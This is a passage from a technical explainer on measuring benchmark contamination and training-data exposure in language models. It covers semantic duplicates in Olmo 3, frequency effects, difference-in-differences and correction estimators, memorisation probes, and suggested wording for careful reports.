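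| Same task, new content | Trivia questions from other publishers | A count of similar questions in a random sample of the stream |
| Source absent | No trivia questions | The full list of sources, and searches for typical phrases from the missing one |

One training document is enough to show that an evaluation item has an exact copy, a near copy or a semantic duplicate in the training data. Claims that the item's source or task is in-distribution depend on proportions, so a single example doesn't settle them. For example, one Danish page in an English corpus doesn't make Danish typical of that corpus.

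The case for calling an unseen item in-distribution is strongest when it comes from the same source as the training data and chance decided which of that source's items the model trained on. Training on some items from a source can also make the others measurably easier to predict, as happened when an OLMo 2 model trained on arXiv papers and became better at predicting ones it had never seen. Test items that are newer than the training pages, or that someone selected for difficulty, may follow a different distribution even if they come from the same publisher.

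It is hard to show that a source is absent from the training data. Even if a developer did not use an exam board's website, it may have used other websites that copied the board's questions. Showing absence therefore requires searching the training text as well as checking the list of sources.

An item can also belong to more than one case. The Pile contains an exact copy of the string of random letters but almost no other text like it. A useful description gives both the closest match and the amount of similar text.

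### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search for semantic duplicates in a public training stream. The search covered a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. It looked for duplicates of questions from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories).

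They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, so a more general problem with the same solution qualifies. For an MBPP exercise that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, they found a training document with a differently written function that does the same thing.

The researchers turned every text into an embedding and computed the cosine similarity between each test item and each training text. For MBPP and CodeForces, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% in each of five datasets and asked a Gemini model whether each candidate was a duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the candidates it had labeled duplicates.

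Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each dataset. Of the CodeForces problems, 75.9% had at least one duplicate among their closest matches, and easier problems were more likely to have one. Olmo 3's decontamination method would have removed only 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates and 5.83% of the CodeForces ones, because it depends on shared wording.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining data and their first judge missed some duplicates. But false matches raise the figures. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a sample the researchers labelled by hand. The second check should reduce these errors, but even if only 1% of non-duplicates passed and the errors were independent, about 63% of items with 100 non-duplicate candidates would get at least one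 false match.

The MBPP result is fairly safe from this problem, because about 40% of the candidates in the top 0.1% were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain, but the closest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems, which is too many for an error rate of a few percent to explain.

The researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected this. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR questions, or even similar problems, in the data they searched.

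### Gains on questions without duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested the effect of training on duplicates. They split each of three benchmarks in half at random, trained Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark each time to see whether it had improved more generally. The training examples included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows accuracy in percent. The semantic duplicates are paraphrases for ZebraLogic and newly generated stories for MuSR.

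| Benchmark | Duplicates | Before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 to 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 to 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 to 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 to 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 to 49.2 |
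| MBPP | Semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 to 67.0 |

After training on 125 MuSR questions from one half of the benchmark, the model gained about 20 points on both halves, so remembering particular questions can't explain the gain. The researchers had found nothing like MuSR in the data before this training, but afterwards the unseen half came from the same distribution as questions the model had trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

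There is only weak evidence that the MuSR gain is shallow. Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the related benchmark, TrueDetective, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. Some of the gain may also come from imitating Claude's reasoning, since a better teacher model produced larger gains.

With exact copies, MBPP accuracy rose by 16.6 points on the copied questions and only 2.4 on the others, which looks like memorisation. With semantic duplicates, it rose by 8.7 points on the duplicated questions and 7.2 on the others, and accuracy on HumanEval, a related benchmark, rose by 11.7, which suggests a broader improvement in programming. The 7.2-point gain could be partly noise, since it is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the scores before and after are independent.

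The ZebraLogic halves are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test set, so many questions in the "unseen" half were not new to the model. Paraphrasing the puzzles while also shuffling and substituting their elements lowered accuracy on both halves by more than 8 points.

The researchers also trained the model on the non-duplicate texts most similar to each benchmark. This barely changed the MuSR score, and they conclude that similarity of topic alone does not produce the gains. But for MuSR, the highest cosine similarity in the data was only about 0.4, so these texts were not very similar to the test questions. The MBPP version is a better test, and accuracy there rose by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

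In a final experiment, the researchers tried to match the amount of duplication in real training data. If 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a given MBPP item are duplicates, that item has about four duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 questions. They trained three models for ten passes and compared them with models trained on the ordinary examples alone.

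| Model | Advantage on questions with duplicates | Advantage on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

For Olmo 3, part of the 11.4 points comes from a decline in the comparison model, whose accuracy on these questions fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The two models had done about equally well after five passes, but the advantage for the Qwen models was already clear by then.

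The rate is realistic for MBPP but not for MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data the team searched. Simple Python exercises have many duplicates because so much code does the same basic things, and there is no reason to expect the same of long invented stories. The model also saw duplicates of each question 40 times over ten passes. The experiment shows that a small share of such data can raise a whole benchmark's score, but not how much such data contributed to Olmo 3's published scores.

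### Frequency as a measure of typicality

Researchers can also measure typicality by counting how often the terms in a question occur in the training data. Biderman and colleagues did this for the deduplicated Pythia models, counting only the text each checkpoint had already trained on. They asked the models arithmetic questions such as "What is 24 times 7?" and compared accuracy with how often the first number had occurred. For trivia questions, they counted the training sequences that contained all the main people, places and things in the question and answer.

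In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to rise with frequency after step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training. The gap in multiplication accuracy between the most and least common numbers widened as training continued. Smaller models showed little or no correlation, but they answered so few questions correctly that frequency could make little difference. The counts for the 2.8-billion-parameter model may also come from the wrong version of the Pile, because of the mix-up Kuditipudi and colleagues found. This matters less here than in a lookup, since common terms are probably common in both versions.

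These counts don't measure exposure to the question itself, because a model may have seen thousands of sequences about the people a trivia question mentions without ever training on that question. The correlation also doesn't show that frequency causes the higher accuracy, because common facts may be easier for other reasons.

A model's answer can also depend on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, using different names for the same person or thing. Pythia 12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Changes in spelling had less effect than abbreviations and alternative names.

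Accuracy was higher when the particular name was common in the training text, and often higher still when the person or thing was common under all its names combined. A researcher therefore needs to count both the particular name and all the names together. For OLMo 2, Nishida and colleagues tested checkpoints from the end of pretraining instead of the finished models because their counts did not cover the later midtraining stage.

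Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, extended the comparison to models with private data. They asked 16 models for academic references on 24 topics, and scored how accurate the references were. The scores followed the formula

quality = *σ*(*α* log₁₀ *N* + *β* log₁₀ *S* + *γ*),

where *N* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of academic works on the topic in a public catalogue, and *σ* is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation. The catalogue is only a stand-in for the training data, and a topic with more published works also offers more real references to choose from. With a public corpus, researchers could count mentions of each work directly.

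A model may answer a question about a rare fact incorrectly even if it has learned the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared the most and least popular fifths of a set of facts. Large recent models had stored nearly as many of the rare facts as the popular ones, but were much worse at recalling the rare ones directly. In smaller models, the gap in storage was much wider.

### Does broad training make the distinction useless?

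Some people argue that the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data no longer matters because models train on almost every kind of text. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) describes the intuition that, if out-of-distribution data is just data missing from training, developers can solve the problem by adding it. The paper also points out that new test sets may resemble older text. Its own tests used product reviews and medical diagnoses from after 2021, but the web already contained plenty of similar text.

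Spiesberger and colleagues consider a practical version of this objection. If developers can bring all common tasks into the training distribution, a model may be useful even if it generalises only shallowly. They accept this goal as reasonable but argue that developers should state openly that they have dropped the usual separation between training and test data. They also argue that filling gaps between familiar examples, even perfectly, may not substitute for handling new kinds of problems.

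Experiments with image models give some support to this reply. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, 2024) describes a large web dataset filtered to leave only natural images, so that drawings and other renditions are new to a model trained on it. Models trained on the filtered data still had the old difficulties with unfamiliar domains. The apparent progress of models trained on the full dataset was therefore largely an "illusion" created by training on the kinds of images used to test them.

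There is also evidence that models have made real progress on unfamiliar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that older tests with blurred or compressed images no longer measure out-of-distribution performance, because such images are common in web data. They designed six new kinds of distortion to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on these distortions, which would be surprising if broad training taught models to handle only the distortions they had seen.

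Broad training makes it harder to find unfamiliar test items, but some text is still unlike any given model's training data. Comma's developers trained it on English, so Danish was outside its training distribution even though it was common on the web. A company's internal forms may resemble nothing in a public corpus. For someone who wants to use a model on such text, a high score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will perform.

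## Interpreting a measured behaviour once exposure is known

After searching the training data for every item in a test, a researcher can sort the items into three groups. A seen item has a match, under the stated rule, in the data the model trained on before the checkpoint under test. A similar item has no match, but the data contain a semantic duplicate of it or many other items of the same kind. For an unmatched item, the searches found none of these. The conclusions each group supports depend on whether the researcher measured the loss on a text, accuracy on a benchmark, the model's ability to recite a passage, or something inside the network.

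### Loss on a text

Suppose Pythia 6.9B trains on the paragraph from the old novel between steps 80,000 and 81,000, and its loss on the paragraph falls from 2.00 to 1.97 nats per token. If there was no earlier copy in the training data, the loss at step 80,000 measures how well the model predicted the paragraph as new text. The drop of 0.03 combines the effect of the exposure with general improvement and chance variation, which the researcher can't separate using one paragraph. They can say that the model predicted the text slightly better after training on it, but they need a group of such paragraphs to say that the exposure caused the improvement.

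If the training data contain only a different translation of the novel, a low loss can't come from training on this wording, though the model may have learned the names and the plot. If the search finds neither translation, a low loss most likely means that the text is predictable from other things the model learned, and it is only weak evidence that the search missed a copy.

### Why a gap in accuracy is not the effect of exposure

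Suppose a model answers 62% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. A search finds 100 of the questions in the training data, along with their answers. The model gets 80% of those right and 60% of the other 900. The researcher also tests a checkpoint saved before the model saw any of those 100 questions.

| Questions | Number | Before exposure | After exposure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
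| Match found | 100 | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| No match found | 900 | 58% | 60% | +2 |
| All | 1,000 | 59.2% | 62% | +2.8 |

The model already scored 12 points higher on the matching questions at the earlier checkpoint, before it had trained on any of them, so memory probably doesn't explain the whole 20-point gap. Questions about well-known subjects may appear on more web pages and also be easier.

The difference-in-differences estimate is

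(80 − 70) − (60 − 58) = 8 points.

The matching questions make up a tenth of the benchmark, so the exposures raised the overall score by an estimated 0.8 points, from 61.2% to 62%. Dropping the matching questions, a common remedy, gives 60%, which is 1.2 points below the estimated clean score. In this case, dropping them is less accurate than keeping the original score.

The estimate assumes that, without the exposures, the matching questions would have improved by the same 2 points as the others. It could be too high if the matching questions are about popular subjects, because the model may have learned more about them from ordinary training text. If they would have improved by 5 points anyway, the effect of exposure would be 5 points, or 0.5 overall. The estimate of 8 would be too low if the model trained on paraphrases of some of the other 900 questions.

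The 10-point gain could also partly reflect chance, because it is a net change of only ten answers. If ten answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is roughly 2 to 14 points. If twenty became right and ten became wrong, the interval is about −3 to 19 points.

Questions the model has not yet reached in training are a better comparison group than the unmatched questions. Suppose 200 questions each have exactly one copy in a shuffled corpus. Halfway through the pass, the model has trained on about 100 of them. All 200 appear on web pages and the shuffle determined which came first, so the two halves should be equally difficult on average, and the difference in accuracy estimates the effect of exposure up to that checkpoint. However, with only 100 questions in each half and accuracy around 75%, the difference has a standard error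 of about 6 percentage points.

Before-and-after comparisons are still uncommon. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier model family, compares each contaminated or clean subset of a benchmark with random subsets of the same size. The statistic is

*Z* = (subset's average score − expected average) / standard deviation of that average.

Only HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU seemed to have benefited from exposure. But *Z* would also be large for a subset of unusually easy questions, so a large *Z* doesn't establish why a subset is different. Meta repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths from 10 to 50 tokens because the matching pieces of a question may come from many different documents.

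The researcher should also separate questions found with their answers from questions found alone, as *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) does for MMLU. The report describes a page with only the question as less risky, though it may still give the model an unfair advantage.

Training on test questions can also raise scores on benchmarks that were not in the data. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes versions whose developers deliberately put benchmark test sets into the last 100 billion training tokens. These versions scored up to 17 points higher than an uncontaminated one on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions that the developers had left out, but at most 1 point higher on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story. They had also trained on the benchmarks' official training questions, which may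 explain some of the gain. When this happens, using unmatched questions as the comparison group subtracts part of the effect being measured.

### Removing the overlap and measuring again

A researcher can test whether copied questions explain a result by removing them and repeating the measurement. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) removed them first from the test and then from the training data.

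Their result concerns how closely the vocabulary of a training corpus matches that of a benchmark. They measure this with the cross-entropy

*H*(*Q*, *P*) = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log *P*(*w*),

where *Q*(*w*) is the share of the benchmark's text made up by the word *w*, and *P*(*w*) is its share of the corpus. A lower value means a closer match. From a large web corpus called DCLM, they kept the 20% of documents that did most to lower this number for a group of seven benchmarks. They then trained a model with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens of the selected text. It averaged 62.39% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 58.26% for a model trained on randomly chosen documents, a gain of 4.13 points.

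Choosing documents that resemble the benchmarks might also have favoured documents that copy them. The researchers therefore dropped the 161 test questions, out of 36,934, that shared a run of 13 words with the corpus. The gain on the remaining questions was 4.16 points. Dropping questions is safer here than in the worked example because both models are scored on the same remaining questions and the result is the difference between their scores.

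For the second check, they deleted every training document that shared a 13-word run with any of about 303,000 benchmark items, which removed 0.13% of the 630 million documents. They then repeated the selection and trained new models from scratch. The gain was 3.40 points, 0.73 points smaller than before. Most of that decline came from a higher score for the random-document model. Since scores vary by about half a point between training runs, the decline may be noise.

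Retraining is the stronger check because dropping questions leaves the model unchanged. If copies of some questions had helped the model answer others, that benefit would remain after dropping the copied questions but not after retraining without the copies. Kim and colleagues conclude that contamination can't explain the gain. Their conclusion holds for copies that share 13 consecutive words with a question, but neither check would catch paraphrases. The selection may even favour paraphrases, because they share much of a question's vocabulary.

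The researchers are more cautious about a separate comparison of whole corpora. The corpus with the most matches for MMLU and SciQ (a set of science questions) also produced the highest scores on both, so the researchers don't rule out that contamination contributed. They are less concerned about BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, even though about 11% of its items had a match in a sample of one corpus, because the test gives the model the passage anyway and the passage doesn't contain the yes-or-no label.

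The gain also shows that training text closer to a test can raise the score on that test by several points, even if none of the text is copied from it. The benefit need not extend to other tests. Larger models trained on documents selected for three other benchmarks scored about 1.7 points below the random-document models on the original seven.

### Correcting a contaminated score

Wei and colleagues propose a different remedy in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. Developers would insert some test questions into the training data at known, random rates, which the paper calls spiking. Because they would know how often the model trained on each of these questions, they could use them to calibrate a contamination detector for the rest.

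The correction uses two predictions for each question *i*. The first, *m*ᵢ, is the probability that the question was in the training data. The second, *c*ᵢ, is the probability that the model would have answered it correctly without contamination. If *y*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the four estimates of the clean score on *n* questions are:

| Estimator | Formula | What it does |
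|---|---|---|
| Naive | Σ *y*ᵢ / *n* | Uses the score as it is |
| Weighting | Σ (1 − *m*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ / Σ (1 − *m*ᵢ) | Gives less weight to questions that were probably in training |
| Imputation | Σ *c*ᵢ / *n* | Replaces every answer with a prediction |
| Combined | Σ [*m*ᵢ*c*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ] / *n* | Replaces answers only to the extent that contamination is likely |

With a public training record, the lookup can replace the detector, so *m*ᵢ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Weighting is then the same as dropping the matches, which gives 60% in the worked example. If the predictions for the 100 matching questions average 72%, the combined estimator gives (72 + 540)/1,000 = 61.2%.

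Wei and colleagues tested the estimators on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models, which come in contaminated and clean versions. They repeatedly drew sets of 500 questions, 30% of which the contaminated model had trained on, and tried to recover the clean model's accuracy. They used the membership inference method Min-K%++ as the detector and predicted correctness from another model's confidence in the right answer (Qwen3 8B). The table shows the root-mean-square error on MMLU, in percentage points.

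| Contaminated questions | Naive | Weighting | Imputation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium ones, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

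When contamination is random, the clean questions are representative, so dropping the contaminated ones should be enough. Weighting still has an error of several points at 16 or more copies because the detector makes mistakes. A perfect lookup would leave only sampling error, at most about 1.5 points for 350 clean questions out of 500. That is about as accurate as the combined estimator and doesn't require predicting correctness.

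Even an accurate lookup doesn't recover the clean score when contamination depends on difficulty. Suppose that, without exposure, the model would have answered none of the 150 contaminated questions correctly and half of the other 350. Its clean score would be 35%, but dropping the contaminated questions gives 50%. The researcher instead has to predict how the model would have answered the contaminated questions without exposure. On MMLU, this approach, called imputation, had less than half the error of weighting when the hard questions were contaminated.

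If the contaminated questions were easy, the model would have got most of them right anyway, so the uncorrected score is nearly accurate and every correction makes it worse. There is also little to correct when the training data contains only a single copy of each contaminated question. The combined estimator can be less accurate than imputation. On the trivia set PopQA, with random contamination at 64 or 256 copies, its error was 9.1 points, compared with 1.4 for imputation.

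Calibrating the detector takes only about ten spiked questions, while the correctness predictor needs several hundred clean ones. If the model has public checkpoints, the researcher can also predict correctness from one saved before the exposure, but has to allow for later improvement.

The simulation covers only exact copies. It also uses the clean model's answers to uncontaminated questions, so it leaves out any effect that training on one question has on answers to others. The errors could be larger in practice.

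### Reciting or continuing a text

Liu and colleagues distinguish completing a text from extracting it. A model completes a text if it produces the rest when given the beginning. The completion counts as extraction only if the text was also in the training data, which a lookup can establish. To show that the training copy affected the completion, the researcher also needs a counterfactual model trained without that copy.

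If the search finds only near-copies, they may well explain the completion. If it finds nothing, the researcher should search again for shorter runs and altered copies before concluding that the model generated a long, distinctive passage on its own.

A model's free continuations can also resemble the original without matching it. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) needed historical documents that OLMo 2 had not trained on, to test whether it could suggest plausible events to fill gaps in the record. They took 20,686 documents from an archive of Black writing and thought and searched the released training data for every sentence in them. They labelled a document as seen if its sentences had at least 100 matches in total, which flagged 21% of the documents.

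To check the labels, Sui and colleagues gave OLMo 2 the first 20 sentences of each of 500 seen and 500 unseen documents. The model wrote five continuations of five sentences each, and the researchers compared the words in these continuations with those in the original text. The average similarity was 0.3009 for seen documents and 0.2782 for unseen ones, and the gap shrank as the continuations went on. They interpret this as a small advantage from memory.

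The rule doesn't adjust for length, which makes that interpretation uncertain. The seen documents average about 6,700 tokens and the unseen ones about 1,900. A long interview full of common sentences like "Thank you very much" could reach 100 matches even if the training data contained no copy of it. An eight-sentence letter that appeared in full in ten training documents would have only 80 matches and count as unseen. The similarity gap could therefore come from differences in length or style. The gap shrinks over the five continuations, which fits memory but would also fit text that is easier to predict from its opening. Giving the same openings to a model that had not trained on the documents would help separate these explanations.

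For their main experiment, the researchers removed every document labelled as seen. If they wrongly flagged a document, they lost only some data, but missing a seen document could affect the results. They say they designed the search to miss as few as possible, but the high threshold makes misses more likely.

### Claims about internal mechanisms

Researchers also look for signs of memorisation inside a network, often with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to distinguish memorised passages from others, then tested them on passages the probes had not been trained on.

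One experiment used the Pile to verify membership, sampling 4,000 documents and measuring how often Pythia 70M's top prediction for the next token was correct. The 30 documents with the highest accuracy became the memorised group, with 98% of tokens predicted correctly. The controls had the same mix of sources but came from the bottom of the ranking, with 35% predicted correctly. At its best layer, a probe correctly classified 96.5% of held-out passages as memorised or control.

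The controls are also Pile documents, so the experiment compares text the model continues well with text it continues badly, not seen text with unseen text. Of the 30 memorised documents, 28 came from GitHub, where licence notices and repetitive code are common. A model may continue such text easily without having trained on the document it came from. As a further control, Rupa and Andy subtract the accuracy of a probe that tries to distinguish two control groups. This doesn't remove the selection effect, because both groups consist of text that the model continues badly.

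Some of the documents may also be in the tenth of the Pile that the standard Pythia models never used.

In an experiment with seven other passages, the probe's average advantage over the control comparison was 0.323 for the trained model and 0.188 for the same network with random weights. Nearly three-fifths of the signal was therefore present without any training. Training did contribute, because the trained model's signal was strongest in the later layers, where the random network had little or none. But the experiment can't show whether that contribution came from training on those passages or from learning to process language in general.

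With a published training order, the researcher could run a sharper test by choosing documents that are equally easy to continue and appear only once in the training data, half from just before a checkpoint and half from just after it. If a probe could still tell the two groups apart, the difference would probably come from exposure.

Even then, the model might not use the probe's signal to recite the text. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe relied on from one layer's activations, the probe's advantage at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the passages, and their log-likelihood fell by at most 0.116 nats per token.

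### Permitted conclusions

This table gives the most that each kind of item supports without a further comparison, and the comparison needed to go further.

| Measurement | Seen item | Similar item | Unmatched item | Comparison needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss on a text | Exposure may have contributed | Training on this exact wording is not the cause; related text may be | The model predicts the text well, with no known copy | Loss on comparable texts from just before and just after a checkpoint |
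| Correct benchmark answers | Some answers may be recalled; the score is weak evidence of skill on new questions | The model can answer questions of a familiar kind | The model can answer questions for which the search found no source | Scores from before the exposure, or from a model trained without the matches |
| Verbatim completion | The model can reproduce text from its training data | Near-copies or a common template may explain it | The text is predictable, or the search missed a copy | A model trained without the text and its near-copies |
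| A signal inside the network | The signal occurs with text the model trained on | If the signal is just as strong, it is not specific to exact copies | If the signal is just as strong, it is not evidence of exposure | The same measurement on equally predictable texts, seen and not yet seen, and an intervention to test whether the model uses the signal |

For benchmark accuracy, an item counts as seen if the training text included both its question and its answer. If the matching text included only the question, a correct response is better evidence of skill, although the answer may have appeared elsewhere in the training data.

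### Wording for a careful report

A report can state most of these findings in a sentence or two if it names the checkpoint and the matching rule. The details in these examples are invented, except for the figures from the worked example.

| Evidence | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Match with the answer, position known | The model trained on this question and its answer at step 41,007, before the tested checkpoint. Its correct answer may come from memory. |
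| Match without the answer | The model trained on this question at step 12,208. The matching document does not give the answer. |
| Match in the corpus, order unknown | The corpus contains this question. The available records do not show whether the model had trained on it by the tested checkpoint. |
| Semantic duplicate | The search found no copy of this question, but the model trained on a text that gives the answer in other words. |
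| No match, familiar source | The search found no shared run of 13 words in any training stage. The model trained on other questions from the same website, so the score measures performance on new questions from a familiar source. |
| No match, unfamiliar kind | The search found no match, and a random sample of 10,000 training documents contained no questions of this kind. |
| Scores before and after exposure | Exposure raised accuracy on the matching questions by an estimated 8 points, or 0.8 points overall, assuming that both groups would otherwise have improved equally. |
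| Model retrained without the matches | With the same training recipe but without the matching documents, accuracy was 3 points lower. Two runs on identical data differed by 0.5 points. |

Some common terms imply more than a lookup can show. "Unseen" implies that the model had no exposure to the item in any wording, so "no match found" is more accurate unless the item is too recent to have been in the data. "Memorised" is a claim about what the model learned, and it requires evidence that the model does better on the item than it would have without the exposure. "Contaminated" can describe a benchmark with three matches or three hundred, so a report that uses the term should also give the number of matches. A claim that an item is "in-distribution" should name the source and training stage.
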